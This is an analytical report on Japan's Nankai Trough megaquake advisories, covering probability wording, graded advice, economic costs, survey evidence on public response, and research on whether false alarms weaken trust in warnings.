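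Experiments on message wording mostly support giving people more information. American researchers including Michele Wood, Hamilton Bean and Brooke Liu compared phone alerts of 90 characters, then the limit in the United States, with messages of up to 1,380 characters. People who read the longer messages understood and believed them better. In *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018), Wood and colleagues reported that fuller messages also made people less inclined to search for more information before protecting themselves. (The limit for American phone alerts has since risen to 360 characters.)

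Telling people more about the danger is not enough, though. Sally Potter and colleagues (2018) showed 1,364 people in New Zealand a warning about a hypothetical storm. Some people read only about the weather, while others also read about the damage it might do. Those who read about the damage were more concerned and understood the threat better, but they were no more likely to say they would protect themselves. All these studies asked people about imaginary events, so the results are better evidence about which wording works best than about how many people would act.

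### How to describe a chance of 1 in 250

The Cabinet Office changed its description of the probability after 2024. It now says that the chance of a great Nankai earthquake in an ordinary week is about one in a thousand. At the lower advisory level the chance is one in several hundred, or several times higher than normal, and at the highest level it is one in ten or twenty, or about a hundred times higher. (The last multiple is a little high, since seven cases in 103 is about 70 times 0.1%.) This is far better than "relatively higher than usual", because it gives people both the probability and a comparison.

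Words alone cannot convey how likely a hazard is. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret phrases from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Readers tended to give numbers closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended, and their answers were closer to the intended values when the numbers appeared beside the words. For earthquakes, the phrase would not distinguish between advisory levels even if everyone understood it perfectly, because an earthquake is "very unlikely" in an ordinary week, in a week at the lower level and in a week at the highest level.

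Frequencies such as 4 in 1,000 are often easier to understand than percentages. A Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues (2011), which covered 35 studies, mostly about medical risks, found that people understood test results better as frequencies. But people can misjudge frequencies that have different denominators. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Readers could make the same mistake with "one in several hundred" and "one in a thousand", because the safer week has the bigger number. Comparing 4 in 1,000 with 1 in 1,000 would be clearer.

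Comparing a small chance with its normal level is the most powerful way to present it, and also the easiest to misuse. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2012) found that people took more precautions against extreme weather when forecasts described how many times more likely than usual it was. This is an advantage if officials think people ignore small probabilities that deserve a response. But the multiple alone hides the absolute chance. The Cochrane reviewers found the same problem with drugs, which seem more impressive when patients hear only the relative benefit. In its template for the highest-level notice, Osaka prefecture begins by telling residents that the chance is about a hundred times higher than normal and that a great earthquake could come at any time. A resident could easily take that to mean an earthquake is probably coming, when the chance of one that week is below 10%.

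People can also misjudge when the danger is greatest. When Emma Hudson-Doyle and colleagues (2014) gave people forecasts of a volcanic eruption within a stated period, people tended to think it more likely towards the end of the period. After an earthquake, the chance of another is highest at the start, so people who expect the danger to build up will relax on the first night, when they most need to be ready. Officials should add that the chance is highest now and falls each day.

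People may also hear two probabilities on the same evening. The JMA routinely cautions the places that shook hardest that a similar earthquake has followed in 10 to 20% of past cases. In August 2024 that caution applied to parts of Miyazaki, while the 0.4% chance of a great earthquake applied to a coast hundreds of kilometres long. The Cabinet Office now wants officials to explain the difference, which they can do only by stating the size of the earthquake and the place with each number.

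Giving people a probability can improve their decisions as well as their understanding. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to manage a road company. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of ice was above about 17%. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than people who saw only the forecast temperature, and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but people who received both the advice and the probability did best.

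This is good evidence for giving the probability and the advice together, but it may not fully apply to residents. The players made the same decision every night, knew both costs exactly and needed to act at a probability of about 17%. A resident who hears an advisory decides once, without being told the costs, and faces a probability of 0.4%. When Yasumoto and colleagues asked residents about evacuation, few said they would stay away from home for a 10% chance, so a number without advice could make people less careful.

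### Different advice for different people

If being ready to flee can save only some people, officials should vary their advice according to how long each person would need to reach safety, how long the tsunami would take to arrive, and whether anyone else needs that person's help to escape.

Japan already varies its advice by place and person at its highest alert level. By June 2025, 18 coastal municipalities and three mountain towns in Kochi prefecture had designated areas that either everyone, or only older people and those who need help, should leave in advance. At the lower level, officials ask the same of everybody. But Miyazaki prefecture expects the first tsunami to reach the city of Nichinan in as little as 14 minutes, so someone who needs 20 minutes to get uphill may not get there in time even if they are ready to leave at once. In the invented example of the coastal resident, a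 person with a 40% risk of death if the disaster happens should leave even when its chance is only 1 in 300. Officials need not order such people out, but they could suggest spending the week with relatives inland, or help them find a closer refuge and someone to take them there.

On 14 and 15 August 2024, 53 pairs of city employees in Kurashiki, western Japan, visited the homes of 603 people in the tsunami zone who would need help to evacuate. Staff and residents went through the hazard map together and decided when each resident would leave, where they would go, by what route and with whom. In those two days, 230 people completed a plan. The plans remain useful after the advisory ends, when most special precautions stop.

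Operators need to judge whether they could get everyone on their premises to safety before the first wave could arrive. Mihama beach could do so easily. An operator who could not should close, move or shrink the activity for the week. The same reasoning applies when the danger is shaking. The telephone company KDDI postponed work high on its masts because it could not quickly make the workers safe and the job could wait. Japan Airlines kept flying to five airports in the danger area but loaded extra fuel so that its aircraft could turn back. Both companies changed only the part of their operations that would have been dangerous.

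Everyone else can check their ordinary preparations once and then really carry on as normal.

The experiments with phone alerts suggest that people cope well with longer messages, despite the objection that they will not read detailed advice. But those messages did not ask readers to work out which of several groups they belonged to, and some people will get this wrong. During the Kurashiki visits, people discovered that their homes were in the tsunami zone. Before then, they would have chosen the advice for people in no danger. Municipalities should therefore tell households which group they are in before any advisory, ideally by address, and send each group its own instructions on the day. The Cabinet Office's new plan for press conferences also helps by separating a few things that officials should state briefly, such as where the advice applies and the need to flee at the first shaking,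 from others that they should explain at length.

A national test would leave the decision with local officials, who know their coast better than anyone in Tokyo. The government would set the question, and the people who have timed the walk would answer it. A national order to close beaches, by contrast, would have closed Mihama unnecessarily. Osaka prefecture has tried a similar compromise for its messages. After a meeting in October 2024, its municipalities agreed on a common core for their calls to residents, to which each adds what suits local conditions. The municipalities had wanted the same content and frequency at both levels, but the prefecture decided on more urgent wording for the higher one. It was right to do so, because identical messages would not tell residents that some of them have to leave at the higher level.

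### One notice, rewritten

On the evening the first advisory came out, the governor of Ehime wrote to residents in *Requests Following the Hyuganada Sea Earthquake and Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory* (Nakamura, 2024) that the risk of a major earthquake was relatively higher than usual, that one might not happen, and that nobody could predict when it would. He asked them to make the usual checks and continue everyday life without hoarding or spreading rumours. The letter is calm and accurate, but it gives no end date or numerical probability, does not mention a tsunami, and does not explain what to do when shaking starts. It also gives the same advice to everyone, whether they live in a care home by the harbour or on a hill.

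A graded version could read:

> *Ehime Prefecture, 8 August 2024. This advice applies until 5 p.m. on Thursday 15 August.*
>
> *The Japan Meteorological Agency says a great earthquake and tsunami are more likely than usual along the Nankai Trough. The chance this week is about 4 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary week. It is highest now and falls each day.*
>
> *If you are in a tsunami zone and feel strong or long shaking, or hear a tsunami warning, go to high ground at once. To save time, sleep in clothes you can walk in, with shoes and a bag beside you.*
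>
> *If you could not reach high ground in time, stay with family or friends outside the zone this week if you can. If you cannot, ring your town office today and we will help you find a closer refuge and someone to go with you.*
>
> *If you run a beach, an event, a care home or a transport service in the zone, carry on if you can get everyone to safety before the first wave could arrive. Close, move or reduce anything for which you cannot.*
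>
> *If you are outside the zone, make sure that nothing heavy can fall on your bed, check your supplies and family contacts, and then carry on as normal. You can still travel. If you stay by the sea, find the way uphill when you arrive.*

This is about as long as the governor's letter, but it includes promises that a prefecture would have to prepare for. Town offices would need staff to answer the telephone and places of refuge to offer, and operators would need to know when the first wave could reach them. The instruction to care homes is the weakest part, because a home that fails the test may have nowhere to move its residents, and finding somewhere can take months.

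Officials could test such a notice when no advisory is in effect. They could show it once to people on the coast, take it away, and ask which paragraph applied to them and what they would do if the house began to shake at three in the morning.

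## What does precaution cost, and who pays?

The August 2024 advisory began on a Thursday evening just before Obon, the mid-August holiday when many Japanese people travel or visit their families. Over the next ten days, guests cancelled about 12,500 nights at hotels and inns in Kochi, which cost those businesses about 170 million yen in sales, according to Kochi prefecture. The Korea Times (2024) reported the local hotel union's early count of 9,400 people and 140 million yen.

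These figures cover one of the 29 prefectures in the advisory area. The Cabinet Office's survey that autumn counted closures and cancellations but did not estimate their cost.

### The holiday week

Cancellations were higher than usual in Mie, Wakayama, Tokushima, Ehime, Kochi and Miyazaki prefectures, according to Jiji Press. Hotels in Dogo Onsen, the hot-spring district of Matsuyama, received hundreds of cancellations. The Associated Press reported that the seaside resort of Shirahama closed its four outdoor hot springs and its parks for a week and called off its annual fireworks. Wakayama prefecture reported that disruption to the Kuroshio, the express train serving Shirahama, began at 19:45 on 8 August, half an hour after the JMA issued the advisory.

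Outright closures were less common than the news coverage suggested. The Cabinet Office received replies from 571 municipalities and from 406 firms and public bodies, mostly in transport and tourism.

| Response to the advisory | Municipalities (of 571) | Firms and public bodies (of 406) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or postponed events | 37 | 16 |
| Closed or restricted facilities | 31 | 20 |
| Slowed or suspended trains or other transport | 3 | 27 |
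| Limited sales or adjusted deliveries of food and drink | – | 8 |
| Strengthened night and holiday duty | 219 | – |

Only about one municipality in fifteen cancelled or postponed an event. One prefecture cancelled two of its 49 planned events and postponed another. Much of the loss therefore came from travellers who stayed away, although Prime Minister Kishida had asked them to keep travelling. Kishida himself had cancelled a four-day trip to Central Asia, a diplomatic loss that hotel figures don't include.

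In a University of Tokyo survey during the first three days, only 2.1% of respondents said they had changed travel or leisure plans, according to The Japan Times. But even a small share of a country's holidaymakers can leave many hotel rooms empty on one stretch of coast.

### Money lost and money moved

Kochi's hotels could not sell the empty nights later, so they lost nearly all of the 170 million yen, apart from whatever they saved on food, laundry and casual staff. The loss to Japan was smaller, because some guests spent their money elsewhere in the country. One travel firm told the Cabinet Office that it had moved customers' trips to other regions, and another business gained bookings from such changes. If half of Kochi's missing guests took a similar holiday in another part of Japan, the country would have lost only 85 million yen in sales.

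Other spending did disappear. One tourism business said guests from other Asian countries had cancelled and not rebooked. Another had fewer bookings for late August, after the advisory ended. Kochi's figure also leaves out restaurants, souvenir shops and taxis.

With food and water, most of the money moved in time. A household that buys a month's supply of noodles in August can buy fewer in September, and the shops lose little or even gain. The cost falls on whoever arrives after the shelf is empty. Shoppers cleared shelves in western Japan and even in Tokyo, outside the area at risk, and the Summit supermarket chain limited customers to one pack of microwavable rice each. (Rice was already scarce that summer, so the advisory explains only part of the shortage.)

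### Was it the earthquake or the advisory?

Officials in Miyazaki, the prefecture nearest to the earthquake, found it hard to separate losses caused by the advisory from those caused by the earthquake itself. Sports teams called off training camps and hotel guests cancelled their bookings, but the earthquake had also injured ten people in the prefecture and cracked buildings.

The cause of the cancellations is clearer further from the earthquake. The Cabinet Office's damage report lists shaking of lower 5 or above only in Miyazaki and neighbouring Kagoshima, so five of the six prefectures with unusual cancellations had no strong shaking. Kochi had been under a tsunami advisory, but the JMA lifted it at 19:00 that day. Most of Kochi's loss was therefore probably a reaction to the megaquake advisory and the news coverage of it. However, some travellers would have avoided the coast after a magnitude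 7.1 earthquake even without the megaquake advisory. Kochi's count also runs to 18 August, so it may include cancellations caused by Typhoon Ampil, which stopped bullet trains between Tokyo and Nagoya on 16 August.

The Iwate coast is a better comparison. It had an earthquake with an advisory in April 2026 and another with stronger shaking but no advisory that June. If hotel bookings there fell about as much in June as in April, the advisory probably added little to the effect of the earthquake itself.

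### Why was December calmer?

Officials said people stayed calm in December 2025, according to The Independent, but this is an impression and much weaker evidence than a count of cancelled bookings. If they were right, plausible explanations are the season and region, familiarity, and clearer advice.

Season and region alone could explain the difference in tourism. Early December is not a major holiday period, and the April 2026 advisory ended two days before Golden Week, a run of public holidays. The northern advisories also covered only about a quarter as many municipalities. People therefore had fewer trips to cancel, however well they understood the advice.

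The holiday season is a poor explanation for panic-buying, because people need food and water in December too. Familiarity with the system and clearer advice are more plausible explanations, but the evidence doesn't show which mattered more, because both had increased by December. The Cabinet Office's improvement plan had combined more publicity between advisories with better explanations during them. Region may also matter, since the 2024 advisory covered many more people.

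Comparing the April 2026 advisory with December's could help separate these explanations, because both covered the same coast, gave the same advice and fell outside major holidays. The main difference was that by April, northern residents had already been through an advisory about four months earlier. A smaller rise in supermarket sales of water and rice in April would suggest that familiarity matters. Testing the effect of season would require a northern advisory during Obon.

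### Who pays?

Hotels are the first to lose money, sometimes because other firms take precautions. One tourism business told the Cabinet Office that its customers could cancel free of charge because public transport had stopped, while another waived its cancellation fees and accepted the loss. A third hired cars for tourists whose trains were not running and covered the bill when the tourists refused to pay.

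The cost to hourly workers is harder to find in the figures. A hotel with empty rooms needs fewer cleaners and waiters, so some of the money it saves is wages they would have earned. Japanese labour law requires an employer that closes by its own choice to pay staff at least 60% of their average wages, but not if force majeure caused the closure. A casual worker who gets fewer shifts may receive nothing. Tourism and transport firms asked the government to protect jobs if an advisory's effects lasted, and to set rules on whether they could charge cancellation fees.

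Schools were already closed for the holiday, so the only parents who lost their usual childcare were those using the seven nurseries that shut in Kochi. An advisory in term time might cost hotels less but disrupt parents' lives much more. People who depend on care also faced disruption. One coastal town in Kochi urged residents who could not evacuate by themselves to move to a welfare shelter, and assumed they would stay for a week.

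Small municipalities had to open and staff shelters that hardly anyone used. Twenty municipalities in Kochi opened shelters, which together held 63 people at the peak. The town of Kuroshio, where a tsunami could reach 34 metres, opened 30 shelters and cut the number to two after experts reported on the Monday that they had found no abnormal activity.

The highest-level notice would be far more disruptive. Municipalities in Kochi would ask about 92,000 people to leave home for a week, more than left the area around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe in 1976. That is some 640,000 nights away from home, about fifty times the number of hotel nights that guests cancelled in August 2024.

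### Why nobody compensates a quiet outcome

Earthquake insurance normally pays for damage, so it doesn't cover business lost to an advisory when no damaging earthquake follows. A hotel can't easily claim from the government either, because the government ordered nobody to close and asked people to keep travelling. When the special caution ended, Cabinet Office officials said municipalities, transport operators and other businesses could decide whether to continue their voluntary measures, according to Newsday (2024). A compensation fund would also have to separate the effects of the advisory from those of the earthquake, which Miyazaki officials found difficult. If the fund paid for every closure, organisers would have less reason to look for a safe way to stay open.

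The case for reimbursing towns that open shelters is stronger, because they provide a public service. Under the Disaster Relief Act, national and prefectural governments pay for shelters in a disaster, but the Act did not cover shelters that towns opened because of the advisory. Kochi Prefecture had its own subsidy for part of the cost of opening shelters and moving people who needed help, and it reminded its municipalities of this when the advisory began. Prefectural officials think this may have encouraged some municipalities to open shelters.

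The national survey fits that explanation. Only 30 of the 571 municipalities that replied had opened shelters, so Kochi's 20 may account for most of them. Kochi also has one of the most dangerous coasts, which could explain part of the difference.

In 2024 the governors of ten prefectures, led by Kochi's, asked the national government to apply the Disaster Relief Act across the whole area where a great earthquake had become more likely, including towns outside evacuation zones. The Cabinet Office's plan that December focused on publicity, press conferences and planning.

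Hotels could in principle buy insurance that pays out whenever the JMA issues an advisory, so they wouldn't have to prove why guests cancelled. According to the governors' proposal, earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 7.9 strike around the Nankai zone about once every 15 years. If each one cost Kochi's hotels 170 million yen, the average cost across the prefecture would be about 11 million yen a year, and probably less, since most advisories would miss the Obon holiday. The insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its expenses and the risk that hotels in many prefectures claim at once. Hotels and insurers would also have a financial stake in the earthquake's magnitude, which in August 2024 was exactly at the threshold for an advisory.

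Without compensation, the people who choose a precaution often don't bear its cost. When a mayor closes a beach and no tsunami comes, most of the loss falls on hotels and food stalls, but a mayor who keeps it open could lose office if a tsunami kills swimmers. Shelters create the opposite incentive, because the town pays for them and few people come. Mayors therefore have a reason to close too many beaches and open too few shelters. Similarly, a railway company that suspends a train loses the fares, but hotels lose the bookings that depended on that train.

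The guidelines that followed the first advisory may help organisers answer criticism for going ahead with an event. Wakayama prefecture has since published its own guidelines for events. In August 2024, one group held its fireworks after agreeing to evacuate spectators if an earthquake of intensity 4 shook the prefecture or the JMA issued a tsunami notice. This kind of plan costs less than cancelling and still protects the crowd if they have time to get away.

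The JMA does not pay for cancelled holidays, but people would blame it if a large earthquake struck without an advisory. Some municipalities urged it to issue advisories without worrying about whether a large earthquake would follow, while others thought it excessive to ask for a response from places that had barely felt the initial one. The agency's fixed magnitude threshold protects it from pressure in both directions, though officials choose the threshold and can change it.

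### Anxiety and tired staff

Shinya Kudo, a caregiver in his sixties, told reporters in August 2024, "We don't know how to be prepared and to still live normally." A hotel union's figures don't include worry like his. The seismologist Takeshi Sagiya complained that the advisory had made the whole country subjects of an experiment. Some worry is useful if it leads people to prepare, but people who cannot tell what to do worry without becoming any safer.

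Local officials lost part of their holiday too. Of the municipalities that replied to the Cabinet Office, 398 set up a disaster headquarters or something similar. In Miyazaki, officials responded to the advisory while dealing with earthquake damage, and the city of Kobayashi was also responding to heavy rain. This work adds to overtime pay, and tired staff may respond less well if the earthquake does come.

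### What outlasts the week

The advisory also prompted preparations that remained useful after it ended. In the Cabinet Office's survey, 311 municipalities checked their stockpiles, 278 checked how to open their shelters and 93 inspected roads, ports or water supplies. Hotels in Matsuyama set up an emergency radio system. In Miyazaki's coastal towns, 46% of residents later said they had checked their food and water. These checks are cheap, but people have to repeat them as food expires and staff change jobs.

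An evacuation plan can stay useful after an advisory ends. From 22 August to 13 September, one city sent fifty pairs of employees to the homes of people who would need help to escape. The pairs were meant to reach about 2,400 people, and about 1,300 of them ended up with a plan. If a plan stays usable for five years, and the chance of a great Nankai earthquake is 0.1% in an ordinary week, there is about a 23% chance that its owner will need it in that time. The chance during the advisory week was about 0.4%. Most of a plan's value therefore comes after the advisory, and these plans were not ready until it had ended.

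A city could visit the same people in an ordinary month without hotels losing bookings, but an advisory may get attention that ordinary publicity does not. Kochi had promoted the system with leaflets, a prefectural magazine and events since 2019, yet the share of residents who knew about it stayed between 20% and 35%. After the August 2024 advisory, it reached 54.5%. In Miyazaki's survey, however, 48% of coastal residents knew only the system's name.

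## Do people act on advisories, and do they still trust them when nothing happens?

Most people in the danger area heard about Japan's first megaquake advisory in August 2024, but only about a quarter of them checked their food and water. Three advisories have ended without a great earthquake, and there is little sign so far that this has made people trust them less. However, nearly all the evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own behaviour.

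### Who heard, and what they understood

Naoya Sekiya, a disaster researcher at the University of Tokyo, ran a web survey from 9 to 11 August 2024, while the advisory was in force. He received 9,400 replies, 200 from each prefecture. In *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応*, Sekiya reported that 83% of people in the area covered by the advisory had heard about it, 85% of them from television. But only half of the people in the area knew that the advisory covered their home.

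Broadcasters strongly influence what people understand. The research institute of NHK, the public broadcaster, surveyed people online about the advisory and held a symposium for journalists. *How the Media Should Prepare for Nankai Trough Earthquakes* (Yamamoto, Furusawa and Nakayama, 2025) describes both.

Ohtani and Hayashi, in *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, compared public knowledge of the advisory system before and after the advisory. They surveyed 3,200 people in eight prefectures from 20 to 22 August, just after the advisory ended, and analysed the 2,800 who lived outside Tokyo. They had asked much the same questions in July 2023. Between the two surveys, the share who said they knew the system well, or had heard it explained on television, rose from 45% to 77%.

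The true increase was probably smaller, because the 2024 survey left out anyone who did not know that the JMA had issued an advisory. If such people were as common as in Sekiya's survey, the 77% would fall to about 64% of everyone. That would still be a big change, and it is close to the result of Shizuoka prefecture's survey of 5,890 residents between 23 August and 10 September, where the share who broadly understood the system rose from 37% to 66%.

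People also seem to have misremembered when they learned about the system. In Ohtani and Hayashi's later survey, only 9% said it had been new to them on 8 August. In Sekiya's survey, taken within three days of the announcement, 53% of people in the area said they had not known about it beforehand. Many people in the later survey were probably counting what they had learned during the week.

Far fewer people understood how unlikely the earthquake was. The official guideline put the chance at about 0.4% for the week. When Sekiya asked about the probability, only 15% of the answers were below 10%, and 37% were 50% or higher. Ohtani and Hayashi found that the share who thought the chance was at least 50% fell from 62% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, when 31% chose 1% or 0.1%, the two options nearest to the official figure.

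Ohtani and Hayashi suspected that hindsight explained some of this improvement. By 20 August people knew that no great earthquake had come, and they may have remembered expecting it less than they had. They cited Sekiya's finding that three in four people in the area had thought an earthquake would happen where they lived. But more than half of those people had expected an earthquake that was "not large", so they had not necessarily misunderstood the advisory. The percentages people gave are a better comparison. Of those in Sekiya's survey who gave a number, 46% put the chance at 50% or more, compared with 30% in the survey after the advisory. Hindsight could explain that difference, but so could a week of news reports about the real probability.

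### From hearing to doing

Shinya Yasumoto, Sekiya's colleague, ran another national survey in November 2024 and a third in December 2025, after the first northern advisory. The table shows what people in each survey said they did. It includes only people who had heard of the advisory and lived in the area it covered or, for the 20–22 August survey, in seven prefectures mostly within that area.

| | 9–11 August 2024 | 20–22 August 2024 | November 2024 | 10–11 December 2025 |
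|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked food and water | 21.3% | 26.5% | 33.2% | 27.7% |
| Checked that furniture was secure | 8.6% | 5.5% | 13.4% | 16.1% |
| Bought food | 5.6% | 14.5% | 13.0% | – |
| Did nothing | 20.2% | 24.7% | 20.4% | – |

(The questions differed slightly. In the second column, for example, checking food includes fuel, and people had to have made their furniture safer as well as checked it. The last two columns are provisional.)

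More people took no precautions than the 20% to 25% who were recorded as doing nothing. All the surveys counted watching the news about the advisory as an action, and it was the most common one, so people who did only that were recorded as having acted.

Few people did anything that would have helped them escape. Only 6% of people in the area told Sekiya that they had checked their tsunami evacuation route, and Ohtani and Hayashi found that 5% had slept in a safer part of the house. Both precautions were easy, and officials had asked for them.

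People who were already prepared responded most. In *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, Yasumoto (2026) reported the final results of the November survey, which had 9,399 valid replies. Among people in the area who had already secured most of their furniture, 68% checked it. Among those who had secured none, 3.5% secured furniture after the advisory. Of people with an emergency supply of water, 35% bought more, while 10% of those without one bought water. Yasumoto concluded that the advisory had widened the gap between the prepared and the unprepared.

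This is partly because officials asked people to recheck their preparations, which those who had made none could not do. Securing a wardrobe, for example, takes tools and an afternoon. The advisory worked fairly well as reassurance for people who were already prepared, but it did little for those with unsecured wardrobes, who were the most likely to be crushed by one.

Although the response was otherwise weak, many people with holiday plans changed them. Few people in Sekiya's survey changed a trip, but most had no trip to change. Of the 598 people in Yasumoto's survey who had planned to travel or visit family between 9 and 15 August, 36% changed or cancelled their plans. This happened almost as often when their destination was outside the danger area. In Yasumoto's provisional results, about seven in ten of the 186 people who had planned to go to the sea changed or cancelled.

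Sekiya thought the instruction to carry on as normal had drowned out the request to prepare, according to Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024). He argued that officials had softened their message because they feared a panic that never came. The November survey gives his first point only limited support. Two-thirds of people in the area who had heard of the advisory clearly remembered the request to recheck their preparations, and just under half remembered being told to live as usual. The responses are more consistent with confusion than with complacency, since 26% of those who had heard the official requests were unsure what exactly to do, and 33% worried whether it was really all right to carry on.

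Most people's concern also faded before the advisory ended. In Ohtani and Hayashi's survey, 15% had never felt any alarm, and another 39% had stopped feeling it within about three days. Most of the week's extra danger had passed by then too, which makes the early loss of concern less worrying.

### What self-reports cannot show

The share of people who said they had checked their supplies rose from 21% in Sekiya's survey to 33% in November. Some may have checked after his survey closed, just three days into the week. Others may have confused the advisory with another occasion, or given the answer they thought they should give. Nobody verified the answers by inspecting people's supplies.

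The samples also differed. Sekiya prioritized speed, so two-thirds of his respondents were men and fewer than one in twenty were in their twenties. Yasumoto balanced his November sample by age and sex. Both used online survey panels, which leave out many of the very old, who are among the least able to escape a tsunami.

Even accurate survey answers would not show what the advisory caused. Between Ohtani and Hayashi's two surveys, the share of people storing drinking water for a disaster rose from 53% to 65%, and the share storing food rose from 42% to 52%. But as they point out, a destructive earthquake had struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024. Shizuoka's figures suggest that the earthquake mattered a good deal. The share of residents who were very interested in a Nankai earthquake jumped from 62% to 82% after Noto, and was down to 68% just after the advisory. The Noto earthquake seems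 to have worried people more than the advisory did, although they learned more about the system from the advisory.

Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In 2023, nearly 60% of respondents said they would check their emergency bag if the chance of a great earthquake were 80%, and about as many said they would talk to their family or buy food and fuel. In August 2024, only 23% checked the bag, 19% talked to their family and 14.5% bought food or fuel. Ohtani and Hayashi treat this as a gap between what people say and what they do. The comparison is unfair because the actual chance was 0.4%, not 80%, but many people had believed it was far higher than 0.4%, so some of the gap is probably genuine.

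Better evidence would come from behaviour recorded at the time, such as supermarket sales, phone locations on beaches or the number of people at a shelter. The hotel cancellations in Kochi are one example, and they are consistent with the surveys, which found that the advisory affected travel most.

### The northern advisories

The northern advisory of December 2025 reached fewer people than the one in 2024, probably because the JMA issued it at two in the morning. When Yasumoto surveyed another 9,400 people on 10 and 11 December, 59% nationally had heard of the advisory, compared with 81% at the same stage in 2024. In the area it covered, 75% had heard of it.

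The people the advisory did reach were somewhat more likely to act than those surveyed in 2024. In the area covered, 28% checked their supplies, compared with 21% in the equivalent 2024 survey, and 16% checked their furniture, compared with 9%. About 480 people in the northern area answered these questions, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But many of them had just felt strong shaking, which most people under the 2024 advisory had not, so the earthquake itself may have prompted them to check.

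In January 2026 Miyagi prefecture and Tohoku University surveyed 8,892 residents through a phone app. Of these, 57% had known the advisory's name before it was issued and 83% knew it afterwards, while the share who understood it rose from 27% to 49%. People who answer disaster surveys on a government app are probably better informed than their neighbours, so the increases are more useful than the percentages themselves. The prefecture also reported that the advisory had caused no major disruption and that people had reacted calmly to false information.

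Miyagi's second survey, published in July 2026, had 11,350 replies. Television was again the main source of information, but 24% of people in the tsunami zone had heard the news from outdoor loudspeakers or similar local broadcasts, compared with 4% outside it. Loudspeakers can reach people who haven't turned on the news, which matters at night.

April 2026 was the first time that residents of one region received a second advisory after an earlier one had passed quietly, so it is the best natural test of whether people respond less. There is one hint of a decline among officials. Between two successive Cabinet Office surveys of the 189 prefectures and municipalities in the northern area, some measures became less common, including one that fell from 51% to 45%. Officials may have taken the advisory less seriously, or they may have seen no need to repeat what they had already done. Governments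 that had written the advisory into their disaster plans were more likely to have told other departments and explained it clearly to residents, which is a good reason for the rest to add it to theirs.

Researchers could test residents' responses more directly. IRIDeS (2026), Tohoku University's disaster research institute, surveyed 12,754 people across all 182 northern municipalities in March, six weeks before the April advisory. If it surveys the same people again, it can compare how each person behaved during two advisories that both ended without the event they warned of.

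### Do false alarms make people respond less?

People often assume that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible. Researchers have tested this false-alarm effect mostly with American tornado warnings, and they disagree about how large it is.

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009). They studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, had been higher. This held after they allowed for other influences on casualties, such as the strength of the tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

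This study has a great advantage over surveys because it counts real casualties. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms might also have weaker houses or harder-to-see tornadoes in ways the data did not fully capture.

In a large regional survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), people who thought tornado warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical tornado warning. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected how accurate the warnings had been where they lived.

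Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) studied about 800 people and found that those in counties with higher actual false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's own estimates of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record and did not predict whether they acted. It is unclear how a false-alarm ratio could change the behaviour of people who have not noticed it. They may learn to ignore sirens without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way.

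A later set of surveys by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no harmful effect from false alarms. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took protective action. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents tended to think the warnings were more accurate than that.

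Experiments can rule out differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used another version of their road-salting game and varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. Players made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. A small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Showing players the probability of ice led them to follow good advice more often and make better decisions overall.

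Yohei Sawada and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model and did not study people's reactions. In the model, floods and warnings change a community's memory and its trust, which then change how many people prepare. Trust mattered more in simulated communities where flood defences had made floods rare. The study is sometimes cited as evidence of a false-alarm effect for floods, but the researchers assumed that false alarms reduce trust. Their model can help work out the consequences of that assumption but cannot show that it is true.

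### Why the results differ

Players in an experiment see hundreds of outcomes, or dozens in an hour, all from the same source and with a clear result. Residents may go years between warnings, forget some and miss others. They also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado passes five kilometres away, the forecaster may record a false alarm for a county whose residents feel they had a lucky escape.

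People facing a real warning can also check it before they act, by looking at the sky or ringing a relative. A poor record of past warnings may therefore make them slower to respond without making them ignore the warning completely. A survey that asks whether they would take shelter would miss this delay, and even a few minutes can be fatal in a tornado. This could help explain why Simmons and Sutter found an effect on casualties while Lim and colleagues found none on reported behaviour.

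The most reasonable conclusion is that many false alarms can weaken the public's response to advisories, but a few do not destroy it. South Carolina ordered evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996, and neither storm came ashore in the state. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had played little part in residents' decisions about Fran. An agency that issues far more false alarms than it has to still risks weakening the response.

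### Is a quiet outcome a false alarm?

Tornado forecasters can reduce false alarms by forecasting better. But advisories issued at a 1% chance of an event would have a false-alarm ratio of 99% even if that probability were exactly right.

The three Japanese advisories so far carried chances of about 0.4%, 1% and 1%. The chance that all three would end without a great earthquake was therefore

0.996 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.976

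or about 98%. If all three weeks had been completely ordinary, with a chance of 0.1% each, it would have been 99.7%. The record so far therefore gives people almost no reason to change their minds about the system.

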